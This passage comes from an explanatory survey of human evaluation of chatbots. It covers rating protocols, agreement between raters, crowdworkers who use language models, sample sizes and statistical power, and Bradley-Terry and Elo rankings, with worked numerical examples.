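A large win rate alone therefore doesn't show that one protocol is better than another. To show that, researchers would need pairs of replies whose real difference they already know. Under a good protocol, raters should notice added useful content and ignore added padding. Tripathi and colleagues built such pairs for formatting instructions, which a program can check, but the Blender and GPT-2 experiments had no such pairs for ordinary conversation.

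### Protocols in studies of recent chatbots

The experiments in which people rated the same chatbots under several protocols all used models that are now very old. These models often gave replies that made no sense or contradicted each other, and some protocols did well because they made such faults easy to see. Current chatbots rarely make these mistakes, so a different protocol could be best for evaluating them.

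*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used one protocol but varied the question. Its 23,404 participants chatted with two anonymous models side by side on any topic for at least three turns, then chose a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall. The 28 models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, both from 2025.

Only 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Many everyday conversations give neither model an occasion to do anything untrustworthy, and a tie is then the correct answer, so the high rate of ties doesn't necessarily mean that the trust question was a bad one. Under a forced-choice protocol such as ACUTE-Eval, participants who chose a tie would have had to name a winner, and many would probably have named the model they liked better in general. This would have made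 the result look more decisive without adding any information about trust.

Rankings also changed with the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five questions, but Grok 3 was second for reasoning and performing tasks and only eighth for communication style. In the Blender experiment, by contrast, the three questions mostly produced similar win rates when people chose between replies at every turn. Petrova and colleagues chose their four qualities after a pilot study of what drives people's preferences, which may have helped participants tell the qualities apart. Rankings also differed between groups of participants, and age was an important factor.

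In this study both models received the same messages from the user, but each kept its own history. Petrova and colleagues chose this design because two independent conversations can diverge too much to compare fairly. However, it allows the cascading bias that Ma and colleagues found, since a follow-up question may refer to something only one of the models said. Every known arrangement has a drawback, including a fully shared history, which makes a chatbot continue from replies that another chatbot wrote.

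An evaluation can also combine ratings and comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proposes a method for finding the best few items in a larger set on a small budget. Thumbs-up ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and a comparison may involve the two worst items, which is little help in finding the best. The method therefore uses both kinds of judgement and chooses which to collect as the results come in. A chatbot developer faces the same problem when choosing which three of twenty trained versions to keep.

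A result from November 2026 suggests that what raters do before they compare answers can affect which one they prefer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that search documents and write an answer, a narrower task than open conversation. In the first batch of topics, assessors compared the answers as a whole and strongly preferred one system, although the other covered more of the facts that a good answer should contain. In the second batch, assessors listed important facts from the documents before comparing the answers, and they preferred the system with better coverage.

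Making the list may have shifted the assessors' attention from readability to content. But the reversal could also be due to the change in topics, or to chance, since the second result was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

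## Whether different raters reach the same verdict

Two teams that evaluate the same chatbots with different raters may get different results. Some of the difference comes from error, because raters misread questions, click carelessly or waver between two close options. Raters also have different tastes, so one may enjoy a chatbot that jokes while another finds it tiresome. Collecting more ratings averages out random error but doesn't remove differences in taste.

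### Four groups judging the same conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. They reused the 400 conversations between students and four chatbots from their ABC-Eval study, and compared judgements from four groups:

- 46 students, who judged the conversations they had taken part in
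- 8 students from the same university, who only read the conversations
- 32 professional annotators, who also only read them
- 3 chatbot developers, who had not worked on any of the four chatbots

All the groups gave Likert ratings from 1 to 5 and pairwise judgements on eight qualities. Few students were willing to read other people's chats, and the two small groups did not finish. The developers rated only 177 conversations and compared 72 pairs. The table gives agreement on overall quality, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

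| Who is compared | Likert | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting students and annotators | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Interacting students and outside students | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Outside students and annotators | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Developers and interacting students | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Developers and annotators | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Developers and outside students | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Two annotators | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Two outside students | 0.46 | −0.15 |
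| Two developers | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Across all eight qualities and both methods, agreement between groups passed 0.5 in only 6 of 96 cases, all involving the developers. But on Likert ratings of overall quality, two annotators agreed barely more than an annotator and a student did, so much of the disagreement seems to be between individuals, regardless of group. The figures within the small groups are very uncertain, since the developers' 1.00 comes from only 11 comparisons and the outside students' −0.15 from 19.

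The researchers also checked whether the groups drew the same conclusions about the chatbots. For each pair of chatbots, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings divided by the standard deviation. If two chatbots average 4.0 and 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. Among the groups other than the developers, values of d for Likert ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2. The annotators and the interacting students each rated, as a group, about 100 conversations per chatbot. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce an average difference of roughly 0.15 between them, so there is little sign that these two groups saw the chatbots differently.

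Pairwise results changed more than Likert ratings when the group of raters changed, so Finch and colleagues recommend Likert ratings. Likert ratings also detected more significant differences than pairwise comparisons did in the ABC-Eval study, so their stability is probably not due to a lack of sensitivity. Both results come from the same four chatbots, so they don't confirm each other independently.

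The developers saw larger gaps between the chatbots than anyone else, and for many qualities their effect sizes differed from other groups' by more than 0.4. This seems to conflict with their relatively high agreement on single conversations. The researchers suggest that the developers gave more extreme ratings when they did disagree with others. People who build chatbots may notice faults that users overlook. However, three people from one project can't represent developers in general, and a single severe rater could have produced much of the effect.

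### Disagreement that averages out

Raters can disagree about individual conversations and still rank the chatbots in the same order. In this invented example, three raters score the same eight conversations, four with chatbot A and four with chatbot B.

| Rater | A's conversations | A's average | B's conversations | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 3 |
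| 3 | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 5, 4, 4 | 4 |

Across the eight conversations, the correlation between raters 1 and 2 is −0.33, yet they give each chatbot the same average score because their disagreements cancel out. Raters 1 and 3 have a correlation of +0.33 but rank the chatbots in opposite orders. Rater 3 scores every conversation with A one point lower than rater 1 does and every conversation with B one point higher, perhaps because B tells jokes. Because this preference is consistent, collecting more ratings from rater 3 would not remove it.

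Cancellation also requires enough ratings. If each rater had scored only the first conversation with each chatbot, rater 1 would have preferred A by three points and rater 2 B by one point.

Uniformly harsh raters don't distort the ranking of chatbots if every rater scores every chatbot. In the first Alexa Prize, a competition for chatbots on Amazon's voice assistant, Amazon employees gave scores about 20% lower than customers did. The two groups' average scores for the 15 chatbots still correlated at 0.93.

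### Running the same evaluation twice

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) carried out a whole evaluation twice in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, chose a topic and chatted with six chatbots, sending each at least ten messages. After each chat, they rated how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun or that it kept repeating itself, on a continuous scale from 0 to 100 with labels only at the ends.

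Some workers score more harshly than others, so the researchers standardised each worker's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A 60 from a harsh worker can then count as much as a 90 from a lenient one.

One of the six chatbots was a deliberately bad control. It replied with random lines from other conversations, with some of the words replaced by words from elsewhere. When a user asked how it was, it answered, "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job." The researchers kept a worker's data only if the worker had scored this chatbot significantly lower than the other five. This test excludes workers who give everything top marks, but it doesn't require workers to agree with one another, so a careful worker with unusual taste can pass.

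In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed the filter, and in the second, 139 of 248 did, so the researchers rejected 31% and 44%. Correlations between pairs of workers who passed were most often between 0.6 and 0.7, while those between workers who failed were close to random.

Both runs covered ten ordinary chatbots, made up of five models, each with and without an invented persona. The chatbots' average scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. But when Ji and colleagues tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold, the verdict was the same in both runs for only 82% of pairs.

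The correlation is so high partly because four of the ten chatbots were clearly worse than the rest. Among the six better ones, the published averages have a correlation of about 0.82, and one chatbot rose from sixth place to fourth. Both runs used the same marketplace and instructions, so they are good evidence that a fresh sample from one pool of workers gives a similar ranking, but they don't test whether another population would agree. The control only shows that a worker notices nonsense. Someone can pass it and still be too inattentive to choose well between two good chatbots.

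### Changing the scale

Ji and colleagues did not compare their continuous scale with a short one. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, did, using replies from three chatbots to 50 Reddit conversations. They recruited 40 workers for each of four designs:

- **Likert:** workers gave each reply a score from 1 to 6.
- **Fixed anchor:** a human reply counted as 100, and workers scored each chatbot's reply relative to it, from 0 to 999.
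- **Calculated anchor:** the same, except that a formula set the value of the human reply.
- **Ranking:** workers put the replies in order from best to worst.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters' scores follow the same pattern. The "consistency" version ignores differences in how harshly raters score, while the "agreement" version is lower when those differences are larger.

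| Design | Readability: consistency | Readability: agreement | Coherence: consistency | Coherence: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Fixed anchor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Calculated anchor | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales give more consistent ratings. However, the calculated-anchor design also used a continuous scale, and its coherence ratings were slightly less consistent than the Likert ones. The fixed value of 100 may have mattered more than the type of scale.

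Some of the extra consistency may also come with lower validity. A reply can be easy to read and have nothing to do with the conversation, so readability and coherence should differ. In the Likert design their correlation was only 0.1, but with a fixed anchor it was 0.79. The researchers suspect anchoring bias, a tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Workers who gave similar numbers for both qualities would look reliable without having judged them separately.

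Workers who had never evaluated chatbots before were more consistent than those who had. With the fixed anchor, the intraclass correlation for readability was 0.95 for the 33 new workers and 0.37 for the 7 experienced ones. Group size probably explains part of the difference, because the figures appear to describe the reliability of each group's average rating, which increases with the number of raters.

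### Users' own ratings and experts' judgements

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes are not trained as raters, and nobody checks their ratings. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. At the end, each customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again. The most common rating was 5, which 44% of the conversations received. An expert reread 50 of the conversations rated 5 and gave 27 of them a 4 or lower.

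Two researchers then compared 400 pairs of conversations and judged after which one they, as the user, would be more likely to come back. They agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83), but contradicted the customers' ratings in about a third of the pairs. The rate depended on how far apart the two customers' ratings were:

| Gap between the customers' ratings | Pairs in which the experts disagreed |
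|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point gap therefore predicted the experts' choice little better than a coin toss. Liang and colleagues treat the disagreement as noise in the customers' ratings, and much of it probably is. The two ratings in each pair came from different customers, and one customer's 4 may express as much enthusiasm as another's 5. All the conversations were also with the same chatbot, so many of the real differences must have been small.

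But the experts could be wrong too. The customers were predicting their own behaviour, and an expert reading a transcript can't know that someone was delighted by a clumsy conversation about a favourite film. The two trained colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.83, so they shared a standard, but it may not be the customers' standard. Records of which customers came back would have been a better test of both groups' judgements.

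### Workers who use language models

Quality control now has to deal with workers who let a language model do the task. Graham, Qureshi and colleagues used Ji and colleagues' method in a chatbot competition, reported in *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024). Only 84 of 476 Mechanical Turk workers (18%) passed the quality control. Careless clicking or automated answers could explain the low pass rate. Of the seven chatbots, one was clearly best, one was clearly worst, and the other five tied.

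Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform designed for research, in the summer of 2025. They flagged respondents who admitted using a language model or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of 50 on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

Only 67% of flagged respondents correctly answered a simple multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Language models answer this question easily, so Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked at random on the rest. Random clicks pull a win rate towards 50%. If the true win rate is 70% and a fifth of the raters click at random, the measured rate is 66%. Raters who copy a model's choices pull the result towards that model's preferences.

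Attempts to stop respondents from using language models had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29% of respondents gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. On Prolific, none of the 50 respondents who were politely asked not to use AI were flagged, though the drop from four people to none could be chance.

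A much larger study suggests the problem on Prolific is limited. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to their records of 712,930 Prolific tasks. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the tasks. Most of the workers (68%) had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate could be higher, since three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots whose histories the researchers didn't have. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly.

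*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes an earlier and seemingly far worse case on Prolific, in which 45% of participants in one study copied or pasted text. That figure is an upper limit for one task, because people also copy and paste for innocent reasons.

About half of the assisted tasks in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers checks only open text, so it would miss these. Researchers also approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted tasks, which gives workers little reason to stop.

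A click on "A" contains no writing style for a detector to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose checking instead whether a worker's answers contain information that a language model's answers don't. Applied to pairwise preferences, their method would have three steps:

1. The researcher has a language model judge all the pairs, and sets aside those where it chose A.
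2. Within this set, the researcher measures how often a worker and a second worker give the same verdict on the same pair.
3. The researcher subtracts how often the first worker's verdict on one pair matches the second worker's verdict on a different pair.

Suppose the second worker chooses A for 80% of the pairs in the set. A worker who copies the model always chooses A, and so matches the second worker 80% of the time whether they judge the same pair or different pairs, which gives a score of zero. A careful worker who also chooses A 80% of the time would match the second worker on different pairs 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If the two notice the same faults, they might match on the same pair 85% of the time, for a score of 0.17 (0.85 − 0.68).

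The method handles workers who copy a model or answer at random, but Zhang and colleagues found that its assumptions are too strong to rule out more sophisticated mixtures of human and model answers. It also rewards agreement with other people, so a careful worker with unusual taste could score as badly as one who cheats.

Researchers sometimes show raters a model's suggestions to help them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which suggestions did not make people faster but moved their labels towards the model's. Testing models against these labels raised their F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A language-model judge would likewise look more accurate if it were tested against verdicts from people who had seen a model's verdict first.

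### Preferences by age, ethnicity and politics

Careful and honest raters still disagree somewhat. In a study of 28 models, Petrova and colleagues recruited participants from Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then compared each model's rank within each group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

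Mistral's Magistral Medium shows the effect of age most clearly. Among people aged 18 to 34 it ranked first in the United States and second in Britain, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older participants in both countries. Older people also declared slightly more ties (12.5%) than the youngest (9.7%).

Part of the average shift of 2.8 is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and small errors could move them several places. But noise should have affected the ethnic and political groups at least as much, since the sample sizes were similar, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference. That difference may come partly from what people talked about rather than their taste, because participants chose their own topics. For example, if older people asked more about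 health and younger people more about technology, the models would have faced different tasks.

Such differences matter when the raters are not typical of the users. Suppose 70% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. A would win 64% of the votes in a sample that is 80% young, but only 49% in a population that is 30% young. Petrova and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating each group's preferences separately and weighting them by census figures. This corrects for the three characteristics they measured, but not for others, such as education or experience with chatbots.

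*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports that political, age and gender groups all ranked persuasiveness almost exactly as the whole sample did, although individual judgements varied. This agreement may not extend to other qualities, such as which chatbot people enjoy.

### Separating error from taste

A win rate doesn't show whether raters disagreed because of error or taste. If chatbot A wins 70% of the votes against chatbot B, it could be that every rater finds the two close and picks A 70% of the time or, at the other extreme, that 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B.

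Researchers could tell these cases apart by having the same people judge the same pairs again some weeks later, when they no longer remember their answers. If everyone is uncertain, people will repeat their verdict only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If everyone has a firm preference, they will repeat it every time. Real results would usually fall in between. Comparing demographic groups is a weaker test, because it detects only differences in taste that correlate with traits the researchers recorded, such as age or politics.

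If raters disagree mostly because of random error, one average with a margin of error is a fair summary, and more ratings will make it more precise. If they disagree mostly because their tastes differ, the average describes only the mix of people who took part. Collecting more ratings from the same mix makes the average more precise but doesn't show what other people would prefer. Researchers should then say which population the average represents and which groups differ. A developer may also want to offer more than one style, since a change that raises the average could make the chatbot worse for a large minority.

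The distinction also affects which raters a researcher can safely remove. Researchers can use a control such as Ji and colleagues' nonsense chatbot to remove careless raters, whatever their preferences. Removing raters because they disagree with the majority is riskier. If 30% of raters firmly prefer B, this filter would discard all of them and raise A's win rate from 70% to 100%.

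## How many judgements a comparison needs

A win rate from a sample of votes differs somewhat from the rate researchers would get if everyone voted. Larger samples reduce this error. Researchers can calculate in advance how many votes they need to detect a difference of a given size, but very few of those who evaluate generated text do so.

### Sample sizes in published evaluations

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined human evaluations in papers from a 2019 conference on language processing. In 41 papers that compared systems with Likert ratings, 69% of the experiments used 100 outputs or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per output. The number of ratings per output was missing for 34% of the experiments, and the number of raters was missing for 28%. Card and colleagues found only one paper whose authors had used a power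 analysis to choose the sample size. A power analysis calculates how likely a study is to detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists.

*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 89 papers from 2018. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, only 13% of the papers in a later survey, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), stated a hypothesis. The newest survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covered 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. Dialogue was the most common subject, with 40 papers.

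| Survey | Typical size of an evaluation | Reported a statistical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Lee and colleagues | median of 100 outputs and 4 raters | 33% |
| Card and colleagues | 100 outputs or fewer in 69% of experiments | 24% |
| *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* | median of 100 outputs | 23% |
| Mei and colleagues | median of 170 outputs and 3 raters | 9% |

The surveys covered different kinds of papers and defined statistical analysis differently, so the fall from 33% to 9% may not be real. But there is no sign of improvement. None of the 284 recent papers used a power analysis, and 15% didn't report how many outputs people judged. Weak human evaluations also affect automatic ones, because researchers increasingly use human evaluations to check language-model judges.

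Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers who collected judgements to evaluate a model consistently reported less about their methods than those building a dataset. Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022.

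### From a win rate to a number of votes

If chatbots A and B are equally good, A's share of n independent votes varies from study to study around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% threshold, a result is significant if A's share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5.

If A's true win rate is p, its share varies around p instead, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result. For that, p must be 0.842 standard deviations above the upper threshold:

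p − 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives:

n = [(0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The table applies this formula to several win rates. The last column gives the chance that 100 votes will produce a significant result in A's favour, which requires at least 61 votes for A.

| A's true win rate | Votes needed for 80% power | Power with 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 98% |
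| 65% | 85 | 83% |
| 60% | 194 | 46% |
| 55% | 783 | 13% |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 4% |

Halving the distance between a chatbot's preference rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect the preference. A study with 100 votes will probably detect a preference if people choose one chatbot over the other two-thirds of the time, but it will usually miss one if they choose it 55% of the time.

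A non-significant result doesn't show that two chatbots are equally good. If A wins 112 of 200 votes, its win rate is 56%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 63%, so the chatbots could be equal or A could be clearly better. Reporting the interval lets readers see this uncertainty, which they can't judge from "no significant difference" alone.

Small studies also tend to overestimate the differences they detect. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer chatbot B. With 25 raters, only about 30% of studies will find a significant difference. B needs at least 18 of the 25 votes (72%) to reach significance, so every significant result in its favour overstates the true rate. These results average 76%. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers will think B is much better than it is. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 2019 papers. Larger studies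 did report slightly smaller differences, but the correlation was only −0.07 and could easily be due to chance.

### Votes from the same conversation or person

The formula assumes that votes are independent, which is rarely true. If six raters read the same conversation and A happens to tell a good joke in it, all six may vote for A, though they might have preferred B in a conversation without the joke.

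The within-conversation correlation, ρ, measures how similar such votes are. It is 0 if votes on the same conversation are no more alike than votes on different ones, and 1 if they are always identical. With m votes per conversation, the variance of the win rate is larger than it would be with independent votes by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The extra term arises because each of the m votes is correlated with the m − 1 others. With six votes per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The 200 votes then contain as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval around A's 56% widens to about 46–66%. A researcher who ignored the correlation would find a significant difference between two equally good chatbots about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

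Collecting more conversations is usually better than collecting more votes on each one. If votes on the same conversation have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 50 conversations with six votes each are worth 150 independent votes. Doubling the votes per conversation raises this to 188, while doubling the number of conversations raises it to 300. One conversation can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, or five here, however many people judge it.

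Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) found in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* that votes from the same rater can also be correlated. They compared ten chatbots on ChatEval, a platform where workers see a message or short conversation with two possible replies and choose the better one or rate them equal. At least three workers judged each pair of replies, so a set of 200 messages produced 600 votes. The experiments cost about $1,300 in total.

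In one comparison, a simple baseline called ConvAI2 beat Blender, one of the best chatbots of the time, by 2%. Lee and colleagues reread the replies because the result looked wrong, and found 54 cases in which workers had chosen the clearly worse one. Seven workers made all 54 choices, and they agreed with other workers less often than chance would predict. A 2% lead could be due to chance even with 600 independent votes, and the influence of a few workers made it weaker evidence still. If careless workers had instead exaggerated a lead for Blender, probably nobody would have noticed, because the result would have looked right.

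Researchers can account for the correlation with the bootstrap. A program draws whole conversations at random from the data, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original study. It then calculates the win rate and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these win rates forms the interval. Drawing whole conversations keeps related votes together, so the interval reflects the number of conversations as well as the number of votes. If raters are the main source of correlation, the program can draw raters instead.

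### Ties, repeated checks and multiple comparisons

The way researchers count ties can change a chatbot's win rate considerably. If chatbot A wins 80 votes, chatbot B wins 60 and 60 are ties, A's win rate is 57% excluding ties and 40% including them in the total. Lee and colleagues reported scores both with and without ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot gives A 55%. Readers can only compare studies if researchers publish all three counts or say which calculation they used.

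The sample sizes in the table count only votes with a winner, because ties don't show which chatbot is better. Detecting a 60% win rate among these votes takes 194 of them. At the tie rates that Petrova and colleagues found, collecting that many would take about 216 comparisons on which model is better overall (10% ties) and about 554 on trust, ethics and safety (65% ties).

Testing for significance repeatedly as votes come in raises the risk of a false positive. A researcher might test after every 100 votes and stop as soon as the result is significant. With up to five such tests, two equally good chatbots will appear to differ about 14% of the time instead of 5%, because each test adds another chance that random variation will produce a large enough gap. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the number of votes in advance and testing only then, or by using a stricter threshold for each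 test. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall risk at 5%.

Comparing many chatbots increases the chance of false positives. If ten chatbots were equally good, on average about two of their 45 pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.11% for 45 pairs. The correction raises the number of votes needed to detect a 60% win rate from 194 to about 420 per pair. Asking several questions about each pair increases the number of tests further.

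### Power with Likert ratings

Likert ratings have no simple formula like the one for win rates, because several kinds of variation affect them at once. Card and colleagues therefore estimated power by simulation. They chose a true difference between two systems and generated artificial ratings for 200 studies, basing the amount of variation on several large sets of real ratings. They then counted how many studies detected the difference.

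Their simulations and tests used a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the difference between two systems from variation among raters and among items. An item is one message or conversation to which both systems respond. The model for one rating is:

rating = β₀ + W₀ + I₀ + (β₁ + W₁ + I₁)X + e

X is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. β₀ is the first system's average rating, and β₁ is the difference between the two systems' average ratings, which the researchers want to measure. W₀ is how generous the rater is, and I₀ is how well systems generally do on the item. W₁ is the rater's personal preference for the second system, and I₁ is any special advantage the second system has on that item. The last term, e, is random noise.

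The most common design in the 2019 papers, with three workers and 100 items, had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a five-point Likert scale). This result comes from simulations with high variation, which was typical of the real datasets in most cases. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points on a five-point scale) took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

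The small number of raters causes much of the problem. If m raters each score both systems on n items, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power is roughly:

2.8 × √(σ_W²/m + σ_I²/n + 2σ_e²/(mn))

The three σ terms are the standard deviations of W₁, I₁ and e. If they are, for example, 0.1, 0.13 and 0.25, a comparison with three raters and 100 items can detect a difference of about 0.18. Using 1,000 items lowers this only to 0.16, because adding items doesn't average out the three raters' personal preferences. Using ten raters with the original 100 items lowers it to 0.10.

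This limit applies if the researchers want to draw conclusions about people in general. If they only want to know what three particular experts think, the experts' preferences are part of what they are measuring, and more items will help. Van der Lee and colleagues cite advice from psychology that most studies with fewer than 50 participants have too little statistical power.

### The Bradley-Terry model

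Researchers who compare ten chatbots usually want one ranking rather than 45 separate win rates. The Bradley-Terry model produces a ranking by giving each chatbot a single strength, a positive number s. The probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2, the odds of A beating B are 3 to 2, so A should win 60% of their comparisons.

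Under this model, odds multiply. If the odds that A beats B are 1.5 and the odds that B beats C are 1.5, the odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a 69% win rate. Researchers can therefore predict the result for two chatbots that nobody has compared directly.

To estimate the strengths, a program searches for the values that make the actual votes most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, it maximises the sum over all pairs of:

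wᵢⱼ × ln[sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)]

At the maximum likelihood estimate, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between strengths are meaningful.

Leaderboards often convert strengths to a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A chatbot's score is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus any constant. If one chatbot is D points ahead of another, its expected win rate is:

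P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%, a 35-point lead about 55%, and a 10-point lead about 51.4%. Detecting the 10-point lead from direct comparisons would take about 9,500 independent votes.

A Bradley-Terry ranking can differ a lot from a count of how many opponents each chatbot beat. On one set of 200 messages in the ChatEval experiments, Blender beat the most opponents, but Bradley-Terry ranked it only fifth among the chatbots and human writers. Lee and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, the rating system for multiplayer games, which ranked it fourth. Blender probably won many of its comparisons narrowly. A 51% win and a 90% win count the same when only beaten opponents are counted, but both statistical methods factor in the size of the win.

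### Preferences that go in a circle

One strength per chatbot cannot represent every pattern of preferences. In this invented example, 300 people with three different tastes compare every pair of chatbots:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | B | C |
| 100 | B | C | A |
| 100 | C | A | B |

In a hypothetical vote, chatbot A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 200 votes to 100. Each chatbot wins 300 of its 600 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. The actual win rate of the preferred chatbot in each pair is 67%. More votes would not correct this error, because it comes from the model's assumption that each chatbot has a single strength, not from chance. Each voter in this example ranks the chatbots consistently, and the cycle appears only when their votes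 are combined.

Researchers can detect such patterns by comparing the model's predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found a possible case among early chatbots. CakeChat was 0.53 points better than a chatbot trained on Twitter, and one trained on film subtitles was 0.46 points better than CakeChat. The subtitle chatbot should therefore have beaten the Twitter one by about a point, but the Twitter chatbot was ahead by 0.05.

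The gap between the expected and actual results is about 2.2 standard errors if the errors in the three comparisons are independent. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance if the researchers had chosen these three chatbots in advance, but they noticed the chatbots because the results looked odd. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that CakeChat and the Twitter chatbot were easier to compare directly because both were trained on Twitter data.

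### How many conversations make a ranking stable

Another way to choose a sample size is to test how often smaller samples reproduce the same ranking. In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) did this with conversations between pairs of chatbots. Workers read the beginning of each conversation and marked each speaker as human, bot or unsure. The researchers mixed in real human conversations so workers couldn't assume every speaker was a bot. A chatbot won if a worker marked it as human and its partner as bot or unsure.

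The researchers collected 45 conversations for every pair of chatbots in each of three domains. They then drew smaller random samples 1,000 times to find the smallest number of conversations that gave the same ranking at least 95% of the time. Everyday dialogues needed 33 conversations per pair, while conversations about emotional situations and conversations with invented personas each needed over 40.

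These numbers are low because most of the chatbots differed greatly. Many pairs had win rates above 70%, and the weakest chatbot sometimes won only 5% of the time. The hardest pair to rank was two persona chatbots, one of which beat the other 54% of the time. When the researchers removed either of them, 25 conversations per pair were enough, but when they removed any other chatbot, at least 40 were still needed. If 54% is the true win rate, establishing which of the two is better would take about 1,200 independent votes.

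The test may also make the ranking look more stable than it is. If the researchers drew each sample without repeats, two samples of 40 from the same 45 conversations would share about 36 of them. The two samples would therefore usually give the same ranking, while samples of new conversations would vary more.

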